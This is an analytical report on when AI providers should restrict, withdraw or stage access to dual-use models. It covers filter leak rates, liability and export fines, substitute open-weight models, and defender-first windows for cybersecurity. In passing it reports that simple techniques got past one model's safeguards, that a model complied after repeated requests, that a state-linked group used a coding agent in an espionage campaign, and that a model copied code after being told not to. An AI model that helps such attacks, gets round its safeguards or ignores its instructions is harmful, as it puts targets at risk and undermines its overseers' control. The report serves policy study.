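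The basic model shows how it can be reasonable to keep one model in service while withholding the next. In the worked example, the risk ratio was 2.5, and the original filter justified restriction at ratios up to 4.5. Suppose a new model lets each attacker do three times as much harm and gives honest users 50% more benefit. The ratio rises to 5, so the same filter is no longer good enough. The provider should withhold the new model until the filter's leak rate falls below 18%.

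Anthropic made a different choice in June, when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and narrowed it later. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Launching first suits a filter that blocks too much, because the provider can correct false alarms after release. If the main problem is missed misuse, waiting makes more sense, because the provider can't take back dangerous answers that the filter has let through.

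Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough, and that nobody outside the company can check. Anthropic could partly answer this by publishing its target leak and false-alarm rates and letting an outside body measure the actual rates.

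## Penalties, liability and the provider's own interest

A company that decides for itself when its filters are good enough also decides how much risk other people will bear. Unlike the company in the basic model, it mainly considers its own revenue and costs, so its best choice may not be the best one for society.

### The provider's own risk ratio

Suppose a provider receives a share α of the benefit to legitimate users, through the prices they pay. It also bears a share β of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Its private risk ratio is then

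(β/α) × R,

where R is the ratio for society as a whole. The thresholds stay the same, because the screen lets through the same people whoever pays for the consequences. A provider is therefore too willing to open a model when β is smaller than α, and too quick to restrict or withdraw it when β is larger.

In the basic model's worked example, R was 2.5, and restriction was best when R was between 0.125 and 4.5. If the provider receives a quarter of the benefit and bears 1% of the harm, its private ratio is 0.1, so it opens the model to everyone. It earns $45 million, $1 million more than it would with a screen, while society loses about $300 million. If the provider instead bears half of the harm, its private ratio is 5, so it withdraws the model and society forgoes the $80 million that restriction would have been worth.

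The provider's share of the benefit also affects how much it spends on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and extra safety training by the provider makes accidents rarer. The provider gains from this only through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest less than would be best for the market as a whole. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which a company's limited assets matter.

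### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects behaviour. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 the same as one that would cost them $30,000. They therefore take too little care, and may also take up an activity they should have avoided.

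In Shavell's model, the socially optimal level of care x minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. Someone who is liable for any harm they cause, but owns only y, minimises roughly x + p(x)y. When y is smaller than L, each reduction in the probability of an accident is worth less to them than to society.

For example, suppose that misuse of a model could cause $500 billion of harm, and that its provider has $100 billion in assets. A safeguard costing $300 million would lower the chance of this catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. That reduces expected harm by $500 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But it reduces the provider's expected payments by only $100 million, so the provider doesn't buy it.

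This result depends on strict liability, under which the provider pays whenever its model causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would expect the safeguard, a provider without it faces expected payments of $1 billion, and a provider with it faces none. Spending $300 million on the safeguard is then worthwhile, as it would be for any provider with more than $30 billion. Shavell found more generally that negligence rules can lead even people who could not pay for the whole loss to take the right level of care.

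*On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that this ranking reverses when care costs money, as most AI safeguards do. A company that would lose everything in a catastrophe would lose the money it spent on care anyway, so care effectively costs it less. In the example, however, the catastrophe is so unlikely that this effect lowers the real cost of the safeguard by only about $3 million, and a negligence rule still works better.

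US courts can set a standard of care higher than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case involving a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly compare the price of an identity check with the harm from an attack it might have prevented.

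Under a negligence rule, a provider that has taken due care pays nothing for the remaining expected harm, which is still $4.5 billion in the example. If the model's benefits were smaller than that, society would be better off if it were withdrawn, but the provider would have no financial reason to withdraw it.

### A fine for every ineligible user

Penalties can also make a provider too cautious, especially when the law fines it for admitting an ineligible user rather than for any harm that follows. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, 30% of them ineligible under an export rule, and the provider earns a $200 margin on each user it serves. Its screen admits 90% of the eligible users, and it pays a $370,000 fine for each ineligible user it serves.

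The 630,000 eligible users who pass bring in $126 million, which would pay for only about 340 fines. With 300,000 ineligible users trying to get in, staying open is profitable only if fewer than about 0.11% of them get through. Even a screen that stopped 99% of them would leave the provider with over $1 billion in fines. The provider should withdraw the model even if almost all of the ineligible users are harmless.

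The fine in this example is close to the real one. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can impose a civil fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (BIS, *Penalties*). The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because a government shutdown prevented publication of the price data needed to update it, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). A bill introduced by Congressman Keith Self would raise that figure to $1.2 million (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025).

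A provider's total penalty may depend more on how violations are counted than on the fine for each one. In October 2026, BIS settled with Lambda Research, a software company that had kept serving customers on a US restricted list. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) reports that BIS counted every automatic update as a separate export. If it counted each answer from an AI model the same way, a user who asked 100 questions could in theory cost the provider $37 million.

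### What enforcers actually charge

BIS rarely imposes the maximum penalty. According to its settlement guidance, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, many violations come from carelessness or a good-faith misreading of the rules. BIS often closes such cases with no action or a warning letter unless there are aggravating factors. In fiscal year 2025, it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

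When BIS does fine a company in a case that is not "egregious", the starting point for the fine is at most the value of the transaction, or half that if the company reported itself. The table applies different treatments to the example, assuming that each user pays the provider $400, of which $200 is margin.

| Treatment of ineligible users served | Average fine per user | Staying open pays if the leak rate is below |
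|---|---|---|
| Maximum for each of 100 answers | $37.4 million | 0.001% |
| Maximum for each user | $374,474 | 0.11% |
| Maximum for one user in ten | $37,447 | 1.1% |
| Lambda's average per violation | $30,303 | 1.4% |
| Value of the transaction | $400 | any leak rate |

Lambda's penalty was $2 million for 66 alleged violations, even though it had no written export procedures or trained compliance staff. BIS suspended payment for a year and will waive it if Lambda keeps to the settlement and commits no further violations. By contrast, Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum.

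A good-faith defence would therefore change the answer completely if the company could count on it. But the guidance gives companies no right to a settlement or to particular terms. It also treats prior notice, senior managers' involvement and harm to national security as reasons for a harsher response. All three would have applied to Anthropic if it had knowingly kept serving foreign nationals after Lutnick's letter of 12 June. Under the U.S. Code, wilful violations can also bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, a risk that no profit on subscriptions would outweigh for an executive.

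The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told a congressional committee that its financial penalties are too small to punish and deter bad actors. That may well be true for companies selling equipment worth millions, where the maximum fine is twice the value of the sale. For a $400 subscription, the same law allows a fine of more than 900 times the price. A fixed amount per violation is harshest on businesses with many small customers, such as most AI providers.

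### Banks and adult websites

If large penalties for admitting the wrong customer lead firms to withdraw, the same should happen in other industries. Banks can face heavy fines for handling criminals' money, but they earn little from serving a small money-transfer business. Some banks have responded by dropping whole groups of customers, a practice called de-risking.

The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for its 2018 report *Bank Secrecy Act*. It estimated that 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, and that the same share had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high risk because such customers attracted closer regulatory oversight. The closures are weaker evidence than the limits and refusals, since a bank is supposed to close an account that looks criminal.

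Many customers who lost their accounts carried on without a bank. For *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), the same office interviewed 12 firms that sent money to places such as Somalia and Haiti. All 12 had lost accounts or faced restrictions on them, and nine had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers. Cash is much harder for the authorities to trace than a bank transfer. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this switch was.

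Adult websites faced a similar choice when US states began to require proof of age. Pornhub introduced checks in Louisiana in 2023, and its owner, Aylo, said traffic there fell by about 80%. Aylo then blocked all visitors from Utah and, later, many other states. If most of the lost visitors were adults, the check's pass rate was only about 20%. In the export example, that would reduce the tolerable leak rate from 0.11% to about 0.025%.

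*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states that passed age-verification laws with those in a weighted mix of states that had not. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that did not check ages rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. Many people evidently looked for a way around the law, and some probably ended up on sites with fewer safeguards, though the study measured searches rather than visits.

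Both industries fit the prediction, although neither is a clean test. Aylo was also campaigning for checks on users' devices instead of on websites, so leaving a state put pressure on its lawmakers. The firms could also leave more selectively than Anthropic. A bank knows which customers are money-transfer businesses, and a website can block a state by location, but Anthropic could not tell which of its US users were foreign nationals. An adult site's visitors can also find a close equivalent in seconds, while a frontier model's users may not be able to.

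### Changing the incentive

A safe harbour would protect a provider from fines if it had carried out specified checks. In the export example, the provider would keep its $126 million whatever the leak rate, so it would have no reason to withdraw access. It would also have no reason to improve its checks, since a further check that halved the leak rate would cost money and save nothing in fines. Attackers could study the published list of checks and prepare for them. A regulator could instead set a target for the measured leak rate, though a provider that narrowly missed it might again face ruinous fines.

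Another remedy is to give providers time to comply, which Anthropic did not have in June. But a dangerous model would stay open in the meantime, and attackers who hear of the deadline may rush to use it. If the figures in the basic model's worked example cover a year, a month of open access does about $25 million more harm than good. Closing the model for that month would then be better unless the interruption itself cost more than $25 million. Extra time makes most sense for rules like the June order, under which most ineligible users were harmless.

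Making providers liable for harm, instead of for each admission, would remove the penalty for serving harmless foreigners, but providers could still make the wrong decision. In the worked example, a provider that paid for all the harm but received only a quarter of the benefit would have a private ratio of 10, and would withdraw a model that society wanted it to restrict. Victims would also have to show that a particular model had contributed to an attack, which is difficult when the attacker is unknown, and the judgment-proof problem applies again for the largest catastrophes.

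The usual answer to that problem is compulsory insurance, since companies have little reason to insure voluntarily against losses they could never pay. Suppose the provider with $100 billion had to insure the other $400 billion of possible harm. An insurer that could observe whether the provider had installed the safeguard would charge about $400 million a year less if it had. The $300 million safeguard would then be worth buying, assuming the risk and cost figures are also annual.

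If the insurer cannot observe a safeguard, adding it does not lower the premium, so the provider goes without it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that insurance can then make people less careful, partly because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets avoids this effect but shuts out some smaller companies whose services would do more good than harm.

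An insurer would therefore need to inspect filters and keep testing for bypasses as attackers adapted. It would also need enough money to pay claims. Kierans and colleagues point out that US law caps the liability of nuclear operators at the most insurance the industry can buy, so the damage could exceed the compensation available. If the AI provider could buy only $50 billion of cover, the safeguard would save it about $150 million in premiums and expected payments, and it would again decide not to spend the $300 million.

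## Substitutes and whom a restriction delays

An attacker who loses access to one AI model may move to another. If a rival's model is nearly as good, most attacks will go ahead whatever the provider decides, and withdrawal mainly hurts honest users, unless they can switch just as easily. The basic model of the provider's decision already excludes harm that attackers could do by other means. Accounting for that harm separately shows how the best decision changes when a substitute appears.

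### How substitutes change the risk ratio

Let R now be the risk ratio when nobody has a substitute. Suppose that malicious users can replace a share x of the model's capability elsewhere, and legitimate users a share y. The provider's model then adds only 1 − x of the original harm and 1 − y of the original benefit, so society's risk ratio becomes

R(1 − x)/(1 − y).

The thresholds stay the same because the screen has not changed. In the worked example, the ratio R was 2.5, too high for the leaky screen (s = 0.9, e = 0.5), which justified restriction only at ratios below 1.8. If attackers can replace 80% of the capability (x) and legitimate users can replace 20% (y), the ratio falls to 0.625 and restriction is best, with a benefit of $144 million and a harm of $50 million. With y at 20%, restriction is better than withdrawal when x is above about 42%.

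If attackers can replace only 20% and legitimate users 80%, the ratio rises to 10 and restriction loses $164 million. Even the better screen from the original example, which let through 20% of attackers, would leave a loss of $44 million, so the provider should withdraw the model. This might happen when most of a model's users want help with emails and ordinary code, which many models can give, while attackers want a skill no other model has.

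If both groups can replace the same share of the capability, the ratio stays at 2.5, but restriction is worth less, so the cost of checking users matters more. With the better screen and no substitutes, restriction was worth $80 million across a million users, so it beat withdrawal only if the screen cost less than $80 per user. If both groups can replace 80% of the capability, that limit falls to $16 per user.

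The provider loses a departing customer's payments whether or not the customer finds a substitute. Suppose open access produces $200 million of benefit, and the provider receives a quarter of it, or $50 million. If customers could replace 80% of the capability, withdrawal would reduce the combined benefit to customers, the provider and its rivals by only $40 million, but the provider would still lose its $50 million. Good substitutes therefore reduce society's loss from withdrawal but not the provider's, unless competition has already pushed down the provider's prices.

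### Who finds a substitute first

The shares x and y grow as rivals catch up, and they may grow at different speeds. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey builds a model of this process. A laboratory has finished a dual-use model and chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, in which it hosts the model or limits who may use it
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the laboratory publishes the weights
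- safeguarded open weights, which the laboratory publishes immediately with refusals that a skilled user can remove
- minimally restricted open weights, which it publishes immediately with few refusals

The choice between restricting and withdrawing access affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations and often lack the alternatives that sophisticated adversaries have.

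Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ_S per year, and defenders do so at a rate of λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, rates of 0.30 for theft and 0.65 for a rival's release give a total of 0.95, or an average wait of about 1.05 years. Commey uses 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, whose average wait is about 1.43 years.

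Access next year counts for less than access today, at a discount rate ρ. Under controlled access, each group gets a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted access time it would have had if the laboratory had published the weights at once. With ρ at 0.35, this share is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. Adversaries get a larger share than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

If x and y in the risk ratio are the shares of each group that have found a substitute after t years, the ratio becomes R × e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t). With Commey's rates, it falls from 2.5 to 1.8 after about 16 months. A provider with the leaky screen could then return the model to service if all of its attackers were sophisticated and nothing else had changed.

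Publishing the weights may help adversaries more than defenders even when adversaries find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries wait six months on average for a substitute and defenders wait two years, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After one year, publication has still added slightly more capability for adversaries than for defenders (0.68 against 0.61). Opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get the capability, in which case publication gives them nearly all of it.

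To find the point at which broad release overtakes control, Commey uses a simplified version in which harm rises in proportion to capability. The advantage of publishing the weights over controlled access is then

A + B × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ).

Here A is the advantage of publication if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, and B is the discounted harm they would do with immediate access. A is usually negative. As λ_S rises, controlled access prevents less of this harm, so publication looks better. If θ stands for −A/B, the two policies are equally good when

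λ_S = ρθ/(1 − θ).

With θ at 0.7, for example, the threshold is about 0.82 per year. Publication is better if adversaries would otherwise wait less than about 15 months on average for a substitute, and controlled access is better if they would wait longer. Some values of θ give no threshold. If θ is above 1, perhaps because publication would help a great many opportunistic attackers, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If θ is negative, publication is always better.

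Commey's full version compares all four policies and counts large capability gaps as disproportionately harmful. The scores below are in arbitrary units, and scores closer to zero are better. The last column comes from 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Score with baseline inputs | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% |
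| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey assumed the inputs rather than estimating them from data, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. They depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrower and in 32.3% when they are wider. The best window is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, so its length is not a recommendation.

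The amount of opportunistic misuse affects the result more than how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of combinations where there is least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% where there is most. By comparison, it comes out ahead in 25.3% of combinations in the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly and 12.9% where they find them fastest. A provider that studies only how quickly foreign governments can catch up may therefore miss the more important factor.

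The baseline also favours open weights. In it, safeguarded open weights have more than four times the general benefit of controlled access, which has only 18% of their reach among defenders. These figures fit Mythos 5, which a few hundred organisations could use, better than Fable 5, which was open to the public. A provider that hosts a filtered model for everyone gets much of the reach of open weights and can still withdraw the model.

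Commey also treats attackers' and defenders' waiting times as independent, but both groups can download a foreign laboratory's published weights on the same day. Any difference then depends on who can put the model to use. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which a small hospital will not have. When Commey added delays of up to nine months between publication and use, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders got the model working before sophisticated adversaries did.

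### How far the substitutes trail

Nobody has measured how long real attackers or defenders take to find a substitute. The closest evidence is how far the best downloadable models trail the best hosted ones. The UK AI Security Institute measured this gap with 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated network attacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

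The leading downloadable model in that test was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in. GLM-5.2 was released in June. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but on the simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Price may matter as much as capability. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker downloadable model.

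AISI and the US government's CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never ran an attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. It did complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best hosted models.

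The next model narrowed the gap in writing exploits. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing its weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12% of the time and Mythos 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

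The US government put GLM-5.3's overall lag in cybersecurity at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag, using an index built by the research group Epoch AI. The gap looked much wider in tests of long attacks by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

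Dividing the success rates gives a crude estimate of x. GLM-5.3 would replace about 86% of Mythos's ability to write exploits, but only about 26% of GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out a long attack. These figures fall on either side of the 42% at which the decision changed in the example above. They are also poor measures of harm. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker with thousands of targets can profit even with a very low success rate. However, in separate tests, Irregular found GLM-5.3 copying code from memory after being told not to, so some benchmark scores may overstate its ability.

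A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that both models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. A downloadable model that matches last spring's best model may therefore be a poor substitute for this winter's.

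There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, and CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, so a similar lag in biology would be unsurprising. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity results, and biology tests of this kind do not measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

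Honest users can switch to rival hosted models as well as downloadable ones. Less than two weeks after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Security teams that OpenAI had already approved therefore had a very good substitute, while teams still waiting for approval had a much worse one.

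### Diversion and delay

Critics of withdrawal argue that it mainly moves users to foreign models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June withdrawal. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at about half the cost. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the shutdown raised doubts about the reliability of US AI and gave Chinese companies an opening. This is stronger evidence of an opportunity than of many customers leaving.

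Even a short withdrawal could have a lasting effect, because customers who have moved their work to a model they control have less reason to return. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries dependent on US models keep open-weight ones as a hedge. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools too, not just a limited number of customers of closed-model companies.

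Attackers may prefer a downloadable model even when it is weaker, because nobody monitors what they do with it. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents could help criminals at many stages of an attack. CAISI tested the US models with their filters off, but an attacker without a bypass must work with them on. For that attacker, GLM-5.3 may already be the better tool, and withdrawing a well-filtered model would take away very little.

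The case for delay is strongest for attackers with little skill, who cannot steal a model, run one on 64 chips or remove its safeguards. Suppose that sophisticated attackers account for 20% of the possible harm and can replace 90% of the capability, while opportunistic attackers account for the rest and can replace only 10%. Weighted by harm, x is then 26%. With y at 20%, the risk ratio in the example is 2.3, and the provider with the leaky screen should still withdraw, even though withdrawal barely affects the most capable attackers.

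Some evidence suggests that even capable attackers have found the substitutes inferior. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's own coding agent against about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. If an equally good private model had been available, a state-backed group would have had little reason to use an American service whose provider could detect it, as Anthropic did. However, the measured gap was wider then, so the case may be weaker evidence about the substitutes available now.

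Less skilled attackers also face less friction than they used to. They do not need their own chips if they can rent a model cheaply, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused AISI's requests, complied after AISI repeated them a few times. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. If such a model let opportunistic attackers replace 60% of the capability instead of 10%, the ratio in the last example would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1, and restriction would be better than withdrawal.

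Substitutes make the dispute over the bypass more important to the June withdrawal. Many of Fable 5's users could do most of their work with Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, so suppose y was 80%. If the bypass unlocked an ability that only Mythos-class models had, x might have been 20%, since GLM-5.3 was still two months away. The ratio in the example would then be 10, which clearly favors withdrawal. If weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic maintained, x might have been 95%. The ratio would then be 0.625, and the provider should have kept the model in service.

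Which attackers a restriction delays can change within months, so Commey recommends reviewing a release decision whenever a new foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply or defenders fail to deploy the protections they promised. By that rule, the publication of GLM-5.3's weights should have prompted every provider with a restricted cybersecurity model to ask which attackers its restrictions still delayed.

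## Giving defenders access first

Delaying attackers is more useful if defenders use the time to repair the software attackers would target. A provider can arrange this with a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. Policy researchers call the general approach differential access: shaping access so that defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. It ranges from promoting a low-risk tool to all defenders to reserving a very dangerous one for a few selected defenders.

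Repairs made during the window reduce the harm attackers can do once the model is public. In the worked example, the provider with the leaky screen should withdraw because its risk ratio of 2.5 is above the limit of 1.8. If defenders first repaired the flaws responsible for more than 28% of the harm, the ratio would fall below 1.8 and restriction would be better than withdrawal. If they halved the harm, restriction would be worth $55 million. The public gets no benefit from the model during the window, so the repairs have to come reasonably soon.

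### The defender's longer route

A defender who finds a flaw has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything, publish it, and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only one working exploit.

The software industry already gives defenders a head start through responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and usually waits 90 days before publishing the details. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) explains that this works only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime and can't quickly work out the flaw from a published patch. AI weakens both conditions. People using the same model can find the same flaw independently, and the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

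Releasing a stronger model to everyone at once speeds up attackers as well as defenders. Providers can avoid helping attackers by withholding the model from everyone, but then defenders don't benefit either. Giving defenders access first speeds up their work without speeding up attackers during that period.

### A race over 48 weeks

Landolt and colleagues turn this into a game. A laboratory first commits to a window, the number of weeks that only defenders will have its new model. A window of zero weeks is a public release, and the laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides. One defender and one attacker then race over up to three flaws for 48 weeks. The attacker has only the previous model until the window closes.

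Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, with a chance of success that depends on its model. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it. An attacker with an exploit can use it every week, and each use does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch. Installation takes nine weeks whichever model the defender has, based on the software industry's average of about 63 days to repair a known flaw.

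The chances of success show why a head start matters. The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success. Take Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026. An attacker using it has a 0.31 chance of finding a flaw each week and then a 0.26 chance of writing an exploit, so the two steps take about 7 weeks. A defender using it needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch:

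1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2.

An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs about 12 weeks.

This example assumes that every step takes its average time. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker has three weeks before a patch exists and nine more while users gradually install it, and does 8 units of damage in total. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, the exploit arrives two weeks after the patch and does about 3 units of damage. If both sides have GPT-4o, a much older model, the defender is almost five weeks ahead. On these estimates, AI progress has cut the attacker's time more than the defender's.

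The full game gives similar results. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. (Welfare is always negative because the game counts only damage and the defender's costs.) Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race because both sides become more capable but the defender gains little. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, welfare rises from −13.22 to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26.

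Landolt and colleagues assume that the laboratory also loses 0.05 units for each week it keeps the model from the public. With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is then 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Compared with a public release, this window raises welfare by 3.48, and the laboratory loses 1.2. Keeping the attacker behind for all 48 weeks would raise welfare by only about another 0.27, and the laboratory would lose another 1.2.

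Landolt and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the chances of success by varying those chances at random 150 times for each new model, with one flaw present.

| New model | Previous model | Cases in which a window is best | Median window | Reduction in attacks compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
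| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

A window helps least when the new model is only slightly better than the last one, as Opus 4.6 was.

The game is better evidence that a head start helps than of how long it should be. The best window for Mythos Preview doubles from 12 to 24 weeks when a second flaw is added, and real defenders face thousands. The chances of success are also only estimates, made from benchmark results by five imaginary security experts, all played by GPT-5.1.

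The loss from delay matters even more. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which a limited window was best. The 80–95% figure therefore shows that the result holds despite uncertainty about what the models can do, but not that a window would still be best if waiting did much more harm.

The game also has a single defender, who always gets the model and never leaks it. In practice, early-access periods exclude most defenders, and some people who get access may share it.

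### Making defenders use the time

Defenders may also waste a head start. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) examines how to combine early access for defenders with liability for harm. In the paper, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. Early access gives the bank time to repair flaws before an attack begins, and liability determines how hard it works during that time. The relevant liability is therefore the defender's own, whereas most proposals for AI liability concern the provider.

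Making the bank pay for all the harm encourages repairs, but it can lead the bank to spend too much on them, because an attacker who expects repairs will search faster. Suppose full liability leads the bank to spend another $10 million on repairs, which would reduce expected harm by $15 million if the attacker kept searching at the same pace. If the attacker speeds up and harm falls by only $7 million, the extra spending costs more than it saves. Partial liability, under which the bank spends less, would then be better.

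The attacker cannot respond like this during the window, because they don't have access yet. A longer window therefore supports higher liability, and in Gans's main case a long enough window makes full liability best. But a long window also keeps the model from everyone else. When they lose a lot by waiting, a shorter window with partial liability can be better.

Choosing the window and the liability together can lead to withholding, staged access or immediate release. The more valuable wide access is, the shorter the window and the weaker the liability can be. Immediate release therefore presumably suits models whose public benefits are large compared with the harm from breaches, and withholding suits those whose benefits are comparatively small. Tools that help both sides search faster make staged access the best choice in more cases, but they don't necessarily call for a longer window,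 possibly because the bank also finishes its repairs sooner.

Gans's policy results apply when the bank's exposure is initially small. Much real software is probably more exposed than that, given how many flaws Mythos Preview found in it.

### Finishing before attackers catch up

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey's paper on substitutes, gives a simple test of whether a window is worth having. Defenders have to deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. Suppose defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ_S, and the window lasts t years. The chance that defenders finish in time is

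μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)t)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

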